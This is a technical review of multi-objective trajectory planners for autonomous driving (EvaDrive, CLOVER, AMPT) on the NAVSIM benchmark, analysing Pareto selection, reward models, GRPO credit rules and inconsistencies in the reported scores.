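L = −E_gen[Σₘ wₘ rₘ] + E_exp[Σₘ wₘ rₘ] + β·KL

Training minimizes this loss, which would raise the scores of generated trajectories and lower those of expert ones, the opposite of what the main text describes. The main text matches *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, so the appendix probably contains an error. If the training code used the appendix version, training the reward model would inflate the generator's scores, and only the loss on true sub-scores would counteract this. The code would show which version was used.

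The KL term is also unclear. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. In the language-model paper, the term compares human preferences between pairs of answers with the reward model's predicted preferences, and amounts to an ordinary ranking loss on those pairs. EvaDrive uses no human comparisons of trajectories. Jiao and colleagues say the term compares the rewards of expert trajectories with the reward model's distribution over preferences, but these are distributions over different things.

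EvaDrive's equations also leave out an adjustment that the language-model paper makes for stability. That paper replaces the raw difference in scores with −log σ(r_ref − r_gen), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The pressure to widen the gap between reference and generated answers then fades once the reference is clearly ahead, and is ten times weaker at a gap of 3 than at 0. With the raw difference, the pressure is the same at every gap.

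### What each component adds

Jiao and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured PDMS on navtest:

| Version | PDMS | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning only | 83.1 | |
| + two-stage generator | 88.1 | 5.0 |
| + reward model with several criteria | 91.7 | 3.6 |
| + repeated rounds | 93.7 | 2.0 |
| + guides from the Pareto front | 94.2 | 0.5 |
| + adversarial training | 94.9 | 0.7 |

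Choosing guides from the Pareto front adds the least, 0.5 points or about 4% of the total gain of 11.8 points. The version before it already repeated its rounds with what Jiao and colleagues call historical feedback, so the 0.5 points measure the benefit of choosing guides from the front instead of in some other way. Each version has one result, so chance may explain part of this small gain.

The 3.6-point gain from adding the reward model does not show how much scoring several criteria helps, because the previous version had no reward model. A fair test would compare the multi-objective reward model with a single-output one.

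The first gain may be too large because the starting score of 83.1 PDMS looks too low. The version trained only by imitation learning has mean sub-scores of NC 97.8, DAC 95.2, TTC 94.0, C 99.5 and EP 81.5. TransFuser is lower on all of these except comfort, where it leads by half a point, yet it scores 84.0 PDMS. The sub-scores also limit how low PDMS can be. PDMS is the average of S × Q over all scenes, where S is NC × DAC and Q is the weighted average of TTC, C and EP. Since (1 − S)(1 − Q) is never negative, S × Q is at least S + Q − 1 in every scene. Applying the same reasoning to NC × DAC gives a minimum PDMS of 82.7. A planner would score that low only if every trajectory that hit something or left the road had otherwise perfect sub-scores. In practice failures tend to occur together, so a true score of 83.1 is unlikely.

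Some or all of the last gain, 0.7 points, could also come from a change in the criteria weights rather than from adversarial training. The full system scores 94.9 with the aggressive weight setting, but 94.2 with equal weights, the same score the table gives for the version without adversarial training. Jiao and colleagues do not state which weights each row of the table uses.

EvaDrive's reported PDMS also rises with the number of candidates, from 90.5 with 16 to 92.9 with 32 and 94.85 with either 64 or 128. The result for 128 cannot be right, because its mean EP of 91.3 and mean TTC of 95.1 limit PDMS to 94.3 even if no trajectory causes a collision or leaves the road. The result for 64 is also doubtful, because its DAC is 96.3, while the main results give 98.5 for a planner with the same number of candidates and almost the same PDMS.

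### Why four rounds do worse than two

More rounds do not keep improving the plan:

| Rounds | PDMS | Time per plan | Average front size | Average crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1 | 45 ms | | |
| 2 | 94.9 | 69 ms | 8.5 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 94.8 | 104 ms | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 93.6 | 145 ms | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The second round raises the score by 1.8 points and adds 24 milliseconds. The third leaves the score unchanged, and the fourth lowers it by 1.2 points, to only 0.6 above the single-round score. Jiao and colleagues suggest that later rounds adjust small details at the expense of the overall path, that the candidates become too similar, and that errors accumulate.

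The shrinking front fits this explanation, but similarity alone would not cause it. Dominance depends only on how candidates rank on each criterion, so 64 nearly identical trajectories could still form a large front. The average of 3.2 is even below the 4.7 expected for two independent graded criteria, so the sub-scores must increasingly rise and fall together. This could happen if most candidates in a late round are variants of the same good trajectory, and those that differ more from it score worse on several criteria at once. The few trajectories left on the front then give the next round little variety.

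Errors in the reward model may also contribute. Every round selects guides by predicted scores, so a trajectory that the reward model scores too highly can become the starting point for many similar ones. Because the planner discards earlier sets, it cannot return to a better trajectory from the second round.

Repeated refinement does not always lead to such a decline. *EvoAD* (2026) starts from the candidates of WoTE, the planner with an added world model. In its first round, EvoAD only reranks these candidates, which raises PDMS from 88.3 to 90.6. From the second round on, it uses stored feedback from earlier cases to correct weak points in the selected trajectory. PDMS rises to 92.6 after two rounds and 93.4 after five. EvoAD has more room to improve because it starts from a lower score, but it also works on one selected trajectory instead of replacing the entire set each time.

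### How much of EvaDrive avoids weighted sums

Jiao and colleagues call EvaDrive "scalarization-free", which is true of how it finds the Pareto front. A compromise like candidate Q in the earlier example, which no weighted sum would select, can stay on the front and guide the next round.

The description does not fit the training. The generator's update adds up one term per criterion, but the terms can be merged:

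Σₘ wₘ E_gen[∇ log π(a | s) · rₘ] = E_gen[∇ log π(a | s) · Σₘ wₘ rₘ]

The right side is the standard update for a single reward equal to the weighted sum. For given weights and predictions, keeping the vector does not change this update. Training would therefore favor P or R over Q, even though Pareto selection keeps Q.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their equations use a weighted sum, which they say makes the problem computationally tractable. They also tried learning the weights, but training shifted weight toward the criteria whose loss was easiest to reduce and gave too little to harder ones such as safety, so they returned to setting the weights by hand.

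EvaDrive's algorithm selects the final trajectory "based on" the reward vector, but Jiao and colleagues do not specify how. If they use a weighted sum with positive weights, computing the last Pareto front does not affect which trajectory is selected.

The weights also have a larger measured effect than the Pareto front. Changing only the weights shifts the full system's PDMS by up to 1.4 points, between 93.5 and 94.9, while choosing guides from the front adds 0.5 points.

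*Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses EvaDrive together with HAD and similarly contrasts its own method, AMPT, with "reward decomposition or weighted scalarization". AMPT uses Pareto dominance to decide which trajectories are eligible for reward during training.

Jiao and colleagues also compare reward types directly:

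| Method | Reward | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | Single number | 91.7 |
| TrajHF | Single number | 94.0 |
| EvaDrive without adversarial training | Vector | 93.5 |
| Full EvaDrive | Vector | 94.9 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that a vector of rewards works better than a single number. But PPO with a single-number reward scored 91.7, the same as EvaDrive with a reward vector and a single round in the component table. The vector brought no benefit if PPO used the same generator and a single round, but it may have added 1.8 points if PPO used repeated rounds. They do not state which setup they used.

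### The TrajHF comparison

TrajHF does not belong in that comparison. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as a way to adapt a planner to a preferred driving style. Its reward is based on the distance from a recorded trajectory in that style, although Jiao and colleagues describe it as a single reward learned from rankings of trajectory pairs. The reinforcement learning experiments use the carmaker Li Auto's own recordings, not NAVSIM. The NAVSIM score of 94.0 appears to come from the generator before this training, with a filter that rejects unsuitable trajectories among 100 candidates, so it is weak evidence on whether one reward or several work better in reinforcement learning.

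The main results table for EvaDrive also contains the wrong sub-scores for TrajHF. They match those that Yao and colleagues report for the largest version of DriveSuprim:

| Source of the figures | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim, largest version | 98.6 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 100 | 93.5 |
| TrajHF, as listed for comparison with EvaDrive | 98.6 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 100 | 94.0 |
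| TrajHF, original results | 99.3 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 94.0 |
| EvaDrive, aggressive weights | 98.9 | 98.5 | 93.9 | 96.2 | 100 | 94.9 |

The total for TrajHF is correct, so EvaDrive still leads by 0.9 points. In the original results, TrajHF is better on collisions (99.3 against 98.9) and near misses (98.0 against 96.2), although the copied figures seem to put EvaDrive ahead on both, as well as on progress. EvaDrive wins by staying on the road more often and covering more distance. The listed image network is also wrong. TrajHF uses a vision transformer for images and ResNet34 only for laser scanner data.

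### Where EvaDrive stands among later planners

EvaDrive scores 5.0 points higher than the version of DriveSuprim that uses the same small image network, and 1.4 points higher than the largest version. On NAVSIM version 2, EvaDrive scores 86.3 EPDMS and the small DriveSuprim scores 83.1. Both scores use a version of the EPDMS calculation in which human drivers score 90.3.

Ang and colleagues presented CLOVER in May 2026 with a score of 94.5 PDMS. They named DrivoR, with 93.7, as the strongest earlier planner that generates and scores its own candidates, but EvaDrive's published score was already higher than both DrivoR's and CLOVER's.

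Newer planners have passed EvaDrive's score without using its selection loop. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) presents DriveSTA, whose largest version reaches a PDMS of 95.6. DriveSTA generates 64 candidates, refines all of them in 12 further diffusion steps, then scores the refined trajectories and picks one. This raises PDMS from 95.1 to 95.6, the same half-point gain that EvaDrive gets from Pareto guidance, but DriveSTA does not have to choose which candidates to refine. DriveSTA also trains on more than twice as many scenes as the 103,000 in navtrain, so the two planners' overall scores do not show which refinement method is better.

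## Training a planner on Pareto-optimal trajectories

CLOVER and AMPT use the Pareto front only during training, to select non-dominated trajectories as examples for the planner. These examples improve CLOVER's planner. They improve AMPT's planner at first, but make it a worse starting point for reinforcement learning unless they also resemble what the planner already does.

### CLOVER, stage 1: several good examples per scene

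A recording contains only one human path per scene, so Ang and colleagues construct more. They use information that a car on the road does not have, including the recorded future positions of other road users. For each training scene, CLOVER generates 261 trajectories along the route. Of these, 200 hold a constant speed while shifting sideways, and the rest speed up, slow down, stop and start, swerve or leave the road. CLOVER then narrows the pool:

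1. A quick geometric check picks out at most 180 trajectories, most of them feasible or nearly so, for the NAVSIM simulator to score.
2. CLOVER keeps up to 50 that cover different combinations of sub-scores, so that near-copies of the best one do not fill the pool.
3. Where a small sideways shift makes the score drop by more than 0.25, CLOVER adds a trajectory in between to show where the limit lies.
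4. From the trajectories that score at least 0.8, it picks up to eight that lie far apart. Ang and colleagues call these pseudo-experts.

The threshold of 0.8 excludes any trajectory that fails NC, DAC or TTC. It still admits fairly cautious driving, because a trajectory that passes every check needs an EP of only 0.52 to qualify.

The training loss for this stage is

L = minᵢ |τᵢ − h| + 0.5 · meanₑ minᵢ |τᵢ − e| + L_score

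where τᵢ are the generator's candidates, h is the human path, e runs over the pseudo-experts, and L_score is the reward model's error on the true sub-scores. Because of the minimum, each example pulls only the closest candidate toward it. One candidate can therefore learn to brake while another learns to hold its speed.

### CLOVER, stage 2: learning from a frozen teacher

The second stage repeats two steps 30 times, with the image network frozen:

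1. For one epoch, the reward model learns the true sub-scores of the generator's current candidates.
2. A frozen version of the generator, called the teacher, proposes 64 candidates, and the reward model predicts their sub-scores. The candidates with the highest predicted PDMS form one group of targets. The Pareto front of the predicted reward vectors forms another, which CLOVER limits to between two and eight trajectories. For one epoch, the generator learns to place a candidate near every target.

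The main term in the generator's loss is the average distance from each target to the closest candidate. Two smaller terms keep one candidate near the human path and all candidates near the teacher's. The generator thus learns to copy trajectories that the teacher has proposed. If it followed the gradient of the predicted score instead, it could drift toward trajectories that the reward model scores too highly.

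Refitting the reward model in every cycle matters. When Ang and colleagues skipped it and only distilled the teacher's trajectories, PDMS ended between 93.8 and 94.0, slightly below the 94.1 of stage 1 alone. Updating both networks together instead of alternating between them led to the collapse below 10 mentioned earlier.

Without refitting, the reward model's errors can accumulate from one update to the next. If each of 30 cycles changed 1% of the candidate distribution, this drift could raise the average error over all cycles by up to 0.155, compared with 0.01 with refitting.

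At inference, CLOVER still selects the candidate trajectory with the highest predicted PDMS, adding the stabilizing reference only for NAVSIM v2. A compromise between objectives that was kept on the Pareto front during training is therefore selected only if it also has the best combined score.

| | Baseline | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS of the selected trajectory | 93.7 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
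| PDMS of the best candidate | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Average PDMS of all 64 candidates | 79.7 | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| Candidates with a score below 0.50 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Average distance between candidates | 1.8 m | 6.0 m | 5.2 m |

Stage 1 spreads the candidates out, which adds both better and worse ones. Stage 2 removes many of the bad ones and keeps most of the spread. This lowers the best candidate's score by 0.4 points but narrows the gap between it and the selected trajectory by 0.7, so the selected trajectory scores 0.3 points higher. Stage 2 therefore helps by making the set easier to choose from.

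### When an imperfect reward model still helps

Ang and colleagues prove that such updates raise the share of good candidates if the targets that the reward model selects are truly better on average than the current candidates, and if the generator moves toward those targets without changing much in other ways.

Let p be the share of the current candidates in a scene whose true score is high, and q the share among the selected targets. Assume that q ≥ p + ξ for some ξ > 0. Ideally, an update would replace a fraction α of the candidate distribution with the targets. Let η be the most by which the actual result differs from this ideal, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then

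p_new ≥ p + αξ − η

The share of good candidates in the ideal mixture is (1 − α)p + αq, which is at least p + αξ. The share in the actual distribution can be lower by at most η, so it exceeds p whenever αξ > η. The same argument works for average true scores.

Ang and colleagues support the assumption about targets with the shares of perfect scores given earlier, which were 35.4% overall and 69.7% among candidates with a high predicted score. The difference gives ξ = 0.343. If an update replaced a tenth of the distribution, the ideal gain would be 3.4 percentage points, or about two of 64 candidates. The guarantee would no longer hold if the update also caused two other candidates to lose their perfect scores.

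These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because they pool all scenes while the theorem applies to each scene separately. For example, half the scenes could be easy, with 70% perfect candidates, while the other half have none. A reward model that gave high scores to every candidate in the easy scenes would then produce nearly the same two percentages without telling good candidates from bad ones in any scene.

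A comparison within scenes is more convincing. After stage 1, the six candidates with the highest predicted scores average 93.5 PDMS, while all 64 average 73.7, so the top-scoring targets easily meet the condition on average scores. Ang and colleagues don't report this average for the Pareto targets, which can include a candidate whose only strength is a high predicted progress score. A minimum reward of 0.4 for the teacher's trajectories presumably removes the worst of these.

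The theorem also assumes that the generator moves toward the mixture. The loss does not ensure this, because it is zero once every target has a candidate that matches it exactly, wherever the other candidates are. The set did improve, with its average score rising from 73.7 to 82.8, but Ang and colleagues do not measure α or η, so it is unknown how closely the updates follow the theorem.

### How much of the gain comes from dominance

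Ang and colleagues trained stage 2 with three kinds of targets to test the choice of targets. The table also includes stage 1 alone for comparison. The third column shows the number of clearly different endpoints among candidates that score at least 0.8, and the last column shows the average distance between the six truly best candidates.

| Targets in stage 2 | PDMS | Distinct good endpoints | Spread of the six best |
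|---|---|---|---|
| None (stage 1 only) | 94.1 | 10.9 | 2.1 m |
| Highest PDMS | 93.9 | 6.5 | 1.0 m |
| Highest PDMS, spaced apart | 94.3 | 7.5 | 1.7 m |
| Pareto targets | 94.5 | 8.7 | 1.8 m |

Training on the highest-scoring trajectories makes the planner slightly worse than having no second stage. These trajectories tend to be nearly identical, so the generator stops producing distinct alternatives. Pareto targets score 0.6 points higher, and selecting high-scoring trajectories that differ from each other recovers 0.4 of those points. Most of the advantage of Pareto targets therefore comes from diversity. The remaining 0.2 points may also come from diversity, since the Pareto version has the most varied candidates of the three.

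The remaining difference is probably not due to chance, because three runs of the full method with different random seeds scored 94.49, 94.50 and 94.49. However, Ang and colleagues did not repeat the runs with other targets.

The comparison also changes the type of score along with the selection rule. The two versions that select trajectories by highest PDMS use true scores, whereas the Pareto version uses predicted sub-scores. Any candidates with perfect true sub-scores would make up the whole front, so a front computed from true sub-scores would often contain much the same trajectories as a list of the top scores. Predicted sub-scores take intermediate values, so CLOVER's Pareto targets can be more varied. Running the Pareto version with true sub-scores would show how much of this variety comes from prediction errors.

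Other planners benefit from varied targets without using Pareto dominance to select them. DriveSTA, described in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, deforms the human path and keeps up to 32 alternatives per scene. Each must pass every check, score at least 0.95 and differ from the others by at least 0.25 meters on average. Training then assigns up to eight of them at a time to different candidates. This raises the PDMS of the selected trajectory from 93.8 to 94.4 and that of the best candidate from 99.3 to 99.8, much like CLOVER's first stage. However, the higher score threshold makes these examples faster, because a trajectory needs an EP of at least 0.88 to qualify.

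*Drive-JEPA* (2026) also selects several targets per scene by ranking and thresholding simulator scores. Without these targets, the planner's proposals collapse to a single kind of maneuver.

### AMPT: better imitation, worse reinforcement learning

AMPT (Aligned Multi-Trajectory Policy Training) trains a planner that outputs a single trajectory and needs no reward model while driving. The planner combines a frozen vision-language model with a diffusion network that produces the trajectory. It learns first by imitation and then by GRPO, with 16 sampled trajectories per scene.

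Zhang and colleagues compared four sets of imitation targets. All four include the human path, and three add trajectories from other sources, such as earlier versions of the planner and versions specialized for safety or progress. After imitation training on each set, they applied plain GRPO with PDMS as the reward.

| Imitation targets | PDMS after imitation | PDMS after GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
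| Human path only | 86.4 | 90.3 | +3.9 |
| + high-scoring trajectories | 87.2 | 85.8 | −1.4 |
| + high-scoring, Pareto-optimal trajectories | 87.5 | 86.7 | −0.8 |
| + Pareto-optimal trajectories compatible with the planner | 86.9 | 91.1 | +4.2 |

The set that gives the best result after imitation gives the second-worst result after GRPO. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where high scores after supervised fine-tuning do not reliably predict the outcome of later reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, longer fine-tuning on the same data lowered the final result.

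### Why closeness to the planner matters

GRPO learns from trajectories that the planner samples, and these scatter around the target trajectory the planner was trained to imitate. Two targets with perfect DAC scores can therefore differ in how many of their samples leave the road. Suppose the samples scatter sideways with a standard deviation of 20 centimeters. If the target stays 50 centimeters inside the limit for leaving the road, fewer than 1% of the samples cross that limit, compared with about 31% if it stays only 10 centimeters inside.

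The Pareto filter can favor such tight trajectories. For NAVSIM v1, AMPT compares feasible candidates on ego progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort. TTC and comfort are pass/fail, so among the candidates that pass both, the filter keeps those with the highest EP, however little room they leave.

Zhang and colleagues add two tests to prevent this mismatch. The first compares each candidate τ with sample trajectories from the planner trained only on human paths:

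d(τ) = (1 / K) Σ d(τ, ρ), summed over the K samples ρ closest to τ

AMPT accepts the candidate if this average distance is below a threshold. It sets the threshold separately for each navigation command, based on the usual distances between the planner's own samples. For the other test, AMPT generates slightly altered versions of the candidate, varying it about as much as the planner's samples normally vary, and most of these versions must remain feasible.

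A trajectory's distance from the planner's samples can differ from its distance from the human path. At an intersection where the human driver waited, the planner may sometimes wait and sometimes turn ahead of an approaching car. A trajectory that makes the turn is far from the human path but close to some of the planner's samples. Another trajectory may run half a meter from the human path, in a direction the planner never takes.

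This account explains why GRPO would help less after imitation of distant targets, but it explains less clearly why GRPO lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues argue that the samples produce misleading advantages. Making one successful sample more likely may also make its neighbors more likely, and near a tight limit many of those neighbors fail. The comparison does not test this directly, because it includes neither the share of feasible samples after each kind of imitation nor the separate effect of the two tests. Still, the 4.4-point difference after GRPO between the Pareto targets with and without these tests is large for this benchmark.

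Chen, Yang and colleagues found in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) that a planner can also stay too close to one path. Eight trajectories sampled from one imitation-trained planner ended only 0.20 meters apart on average. Samples this similar receive nearly identical rewards, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. The planner's score collapsed to 35.2 PDMS when it trained on scenes selected by difficulty. It reached 89.6 when it trained on scenes whose samples received varied rewards.

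Adding safe alternative trajectories to the training data lowered this planner's PDMS after imitation from 85.6 to 85.2. Chen and colleagues then rescaled the coordinates at each time step so that points far in the future no longer dominated the loss. With this change, the same added data raised PDMS from 86.9 to 87.6.

### AMPT's feasibility-first credit rule

AMPT also changes how GRPO rewards the samples. For each scene, its reference is the highest-scoring feasible trajectory among the human path, the accepted targets and the planner's output before GRPO. Because the reference is a single real trajectory, the samples don't have to match both the best progress of one plan and the safety margin of another.

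A sample can earn positive credit only if it meets three conditions:

- It is feasible, which in NAVSIM v1 means that it passes NC and DAC.
- It does not fall too far behind the reference on progress or on protected criteria such as driving direction.
- No other sample that meets the first two conditions dominates it on EP, TTC and comfort.

Let Â be the sample's ordinary GRPO advantage, with small adjustments for falling behind the reference. AMPT replaces it as follows:

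| Sample | Advantage in AMPT |
|---|---|
| Meets all three conditions | max(Â, 0) |
| Feasible, but fails another condition | min(Â, 0) |
| Infeasible, while another sample in the group is feasible | −λ + min(Â, 0), where λ is a fixed penalty |
| Infeasible, like every other sample in the group | Zero or negative, depending on how severe the violation is |

Suppose four samples pass TTC and comfort. Three are feasible, with EP values of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.50, and the fourth leaves the road. Their PDMS values are 0.958, 0.933, 0.792 and 0, so plain GRPO gives them advantages of +0.73, +0.67, +0.31 and −1.71. Even the slow trajectory becomes more likely, because the failed one lowers the average PDMS. Apart from the small adjustments, AMPT gives positive credit only to the fastest feasible sample. The other two feasible samples get zero, and the failed one gets −1.71 − λ.

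Dominance alone can reward a sample for driving too slowly, so the method limits how far a sample can fall behind in progress. Suppose the reference passes TTC with an EP of 0.85. One sample fails TTC with an EP of 0.90, and a slower one passes TTC with an EP of only 0.30. Neither sample dominates the other, but the slower one has the higher PDMS (0.71 against 0.54). It would receive positive credit without the limit, and the planner would learn to gain safety margin by slowing down. The limit prevents this, and neither sample receives positive credit.

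Under this progress floor, a planner can also get no credit for justified caution. A car that slows near a parked van in case a child steps out falls behind the reference, and the simulator registers no benefit if no child appears in the recording.

If every sample in a group is infeasible, plain GRPO can still reward the least bad one. For example, if a trajectory that hits a traffic cone scores 0.28 and the other three score 0, its advantage is +1.73. AMPT gives no sample in such a group positive credit and instead weakly trains the planner to imitate the safe reference, if there is one. It also gives these groups less weight so that a few scenes where every sample fails do not dominate training.

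AMPT uses the Pareto front only to decide which samples can receive positive credit, and the size of that credit still depends on PDMS and its weights. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives dominance a larger role in training language-model agents that use tools. It sorts a group of attempts into successive fronts, and no attempt on a worse front can receive a higher advantage than one on a better front. In driving, that rule alone would put a trajectory that hits a pedestrian on the best front if it were faster than every other sample, which AMPT's feasibility check prevents.

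### Refinement after GRPO

In its last stage, AMPT looks for trajectories that improve on the planner's current output. A teacher trajectory from the wider pool must be feasible, raise the combined score by a set margin and leave the protected sub-scores intact. AMPT then moves the current trajectory part of the way toward it:

τ(α) = (1 − α) · τ_current + α · τ_teacher

The method tries large values of α first and scores each result in the simulator, because a trajectory that lies between two safe ones can be unsafe. In one round, 39,261 teachers met the conditions before this step, and only 28,910 of them still did afterward.

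Larger improvements count for more in training. Each is weighted by exp(gain / 0.05), capped at 5, so a gain of 0.02 has a weight of about 1.5 and a gain of 0.10 reaches the cap. The planner also trains on its own current outputs to retain what it can already do. AMPT rebuilds the set of teachers after each round because a teacher that improved on the old planner may not improve on the new one. Over three rounds, PDMS rose from 91.10 to 91.21, then 91.37, then 91.45. The increase came from the mean progress sub-score, which rose from 86.0 to 86.7, while the other mean sub-scores stayed the same to one decimal place.

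### What each stage of AMPT adds

Zhang and colleagues report that the feasibility-first rule raises PDMS from 86.5 to 91.0. Mean EP is 5.0 points higher, DAC 3.3 and TTC 1.6, so the planner drives farther and fails less often. But the starting point of 86.5 is a planner without any reinforcement learning. Results from their two main comparisons, placed together, separate the effect of the rule from that of GRPO itself:

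| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human paths only | 86.4 or 86.5 |
| + plain GRPO | 90.3 |
| + feasibility-first GRPO | 91.0 |
| + compatible targets, then plain GRPO | 91.1 |
| + compatible targets, then feasibility-first GRPO | 91.1 |
| + compatible targets, feasibility-first GRPO and refinement | 91.4 |

Plain GRPO accounts for most of the gain, and the new credit rule adds another 0.7 points. Plain GRPO with compatible targets does about as well as plain GRPO with the new rule, and using both the targets and the rule does not improve PDMS further. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the rule would have prevented the decline after training on the incompatible Pareto targets, which would be a harder test of the rule.

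In 658 scenes, the imitation-trained planner had hit something or left the road in all five attempts. Plain GRPO solved 367 of them (55.8%), and the full AMPT solved 440 (66.9%). AMPT solved 93 scenes that plain GRPO did not, but failed in 20 that plain GRPO had solved. Most of the net gain of 73 came from scenes where the original planner had only left the road (45) or only collided (26).

"Recovered" means that PDMS rose above zero, so some of these trajectories still have serious faults. In one example, the car no longer collides or leaves the road, but it still fails TTC and scores 58.3. The comparison covers all of AMPT's stages together, so it does not show how many recoveries come from the credit rule.

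AMPT scores 91.4 PDMS, well below CLOVER's 94.5, but the planners use different networks and CLOVER can choose among 64 candidates. AMPT outputs only one trajectory, so it avoids jitter between candidates. It scores 87.7 on extended comfort, while CLOVER scores 75.5 even with its stabilizing reference.

### When Pareto targets help

Pareto targets improve CLOVER, but they don't improve AMPT's planner without the compatibility tests. A likely reason is where the targets come from. In CLOVER's second stage, they come from a frozen version of the same generator, so they are close to what it can produce. AMPT's pool includes trajectories from other planners, so Zhang and colleagues have to check closeness explicitly. DriveSTA's refinement stage similarly pairs a candidate only with targets that are within 3 meters on average and 6 meters at the endpoint. This limit, together with screening the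 targets for quality and leaving unmatched candidates nearly unchanged, raised PDMS from 93.2 to 94.8.

CLOVER is also less sensitive to a bad training target. If such a target makes one of its 64 candidate trajectories risky, the reward model can still choose another. AMPT's planner produces only one trajectory and drives it, so any risky maneuver it learns directly affects the result.

A set of trajectories must also contain real alternatives for its Pareto front to preserve them. When Ang and colleagues skipped the pseudo-experts and ran only the second stage, CLOVER's score rose by just 0.1, from 93.7 to 93.8.

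Selecting trajectories by Pareto dominance adds only a small gain in both methods. In CLOVER, training on Pareto targets gives a score 0.2 points higher than training on well-spaced trajectories with high PDMS. In AMPT, adding the Pareto filter to score-based selection gains 0.3 points after imitation and 0.9 after GRPO, compared with 4.4 for the compatibility tests.

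## What changing the weights does to conservative and aggressive driving

To make a car drive more cautiously or faster, developers usually change the weight vector. In EvaDrive, moving weight from safety to progress makes the car drive up to 7% farther in four seconds and raises PDMS, but more trajectories collide, leave the road or come too close to other traffic. The size of this drop in safety is uncertain because EvaDrive's two sets of results give different figures.

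### EvaDrive's five weight settings

Jiao and colleagues tested four weight vectors that they set by hand and one that the planner learned during training:

| Setting | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 100 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Comfort-focused | 99.0 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 100 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| Balanced (equal weights) | 98.9 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 100 | 91.9 | 94.2 |
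| Aggressive | 98.7 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 100 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Learned weights | 89.3 | 90.1 | 88.2 | 91.7 | 76.5 | 87.2 |

From the conservative to the aggressive setting, progress rises by 6.1 points and all three safety sub-scores fall. The falls look small because the scores are close to 100, but the number of failures grows by about half or more:

| Failures per 1,000 scenes | Conservative | Aggressive | Increase |
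|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision (NC) | 9 | 13 | 44% |
| Leaving the drivable area (DAC) | 12 | 21 | 75% |
| Too close to other traffic (TTC) | 29 | 42 | 45% |

The collision figures are minimums, because hitting a static object lowers the NC score by only half. Over the 12,146 scenes of navtest, the car leaves the road about 109 more times under the aggressive setting. In a scene where a car could safely cover 40 meters in four seconds, the extra progress is 2.4 meters, or about a quarter of a second of driving.

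The comfort-focused setting cannot raise the comfort score, which is already 100 with equal weights. The car mainly makes less progress than in the balanced setting, so this is a milder version of the conservative setting. Extended comfort (EC), which measures jumps between successive plans, could show a difference, but Jiao and colleagues report it only for the aggressive setting.

### Why the aggressive setting gets the highest score

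Progress makes up 5/12 of the weighted part of PDMS, so the 6.1 additional points of progress add 2.5 points to PDMS. The drop in TTC subtracts 0.5. The extra collisions and road departures, 13 per thousand scenes, lower the score by at most another 1.3, and by less if the failing trajectories would have scored poorly anyway. The aggressive setting should therefore score at least 0.7 points higher, and its reported lead is 1.4. About 21 extra collisions or road departures per thousand scenes would cancel the lead.

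Progress also has the most room for improvement. Starting from the conservative setting, a perfect progress score would add 5.3 points to PDMS, compared with at most 2.1 for perfect NC and DAC scores and 1.2 for a perfect TTC score.

The same effect influences the ranking of different planners. In the results listed in *Driving on Registers*, Centaur, a planner that keeps adapting its network during the test, is safer than the largest version of DriveSuprim on every safety sub-score:

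| Planner | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| DriveSuprim, largest version | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |

DriveSuprim loses nearly three times as many points to collisions as Centaur but ranks higher because it drives farther. Progress can make up for collisions only up to a point. PDM-Closed makes almost all the progress it could, but it ranks below both because it has at least 54 collisions per thousand scenes and frequent near misses.

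DriveSTA, the planner from *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, reaches 95.14 PDMS when trained only on NAVSIM's planning data. The bound on average scores implies that its mean EP is at least 88.3, compared with 87.5 for human drivers.

In NAVSIM version 2, where progress counts for only 5/16 of the weighted part, the same changes in progress and TTC would raise the aggressive setting's score by 1.5 points before accounting for extra failures, and by 0.2 to 1.5 points after. This assumes the sub-scores added in version 2 stay the same, which is unlikely for a faster car. The aggressive setting's EP on version 2 is 96.6, compared with 87.4 for human drivers. Jiao and colleagues tested only the aggressive setting on this version, so the conservative setting might do as well or better there.

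### How conservative the conservative setting is

The conservative setting has an EP of 87.2, about as much progress as human drivers make, so it is cautious only compared with EvaDrive's other settings. None of the hand-set weights produced a car that makes clearly less progress than people do, and PDMS would penalize one that did.

EvaDrive's main results table has different sub-scores for the same two styles, although the PDMS values are identical:

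| Setting | Source | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Style comparison | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Conservative | Main results | 98.9 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| Aggressive | Style comparison | 98.7 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Aggressive | Main results | 98.9 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 94.9 |

In the main results, the conservative car drives farther than people. Aggressive driving adds 3.4 points of progress, while NC stays the same and only one more trajectory per thousand leaves the road. These results would mean that EvaDrive gains progress with almost no loss of safety, but the style comparison shows a clear trade-off, with nine more trajectories per thousand leaving the road.

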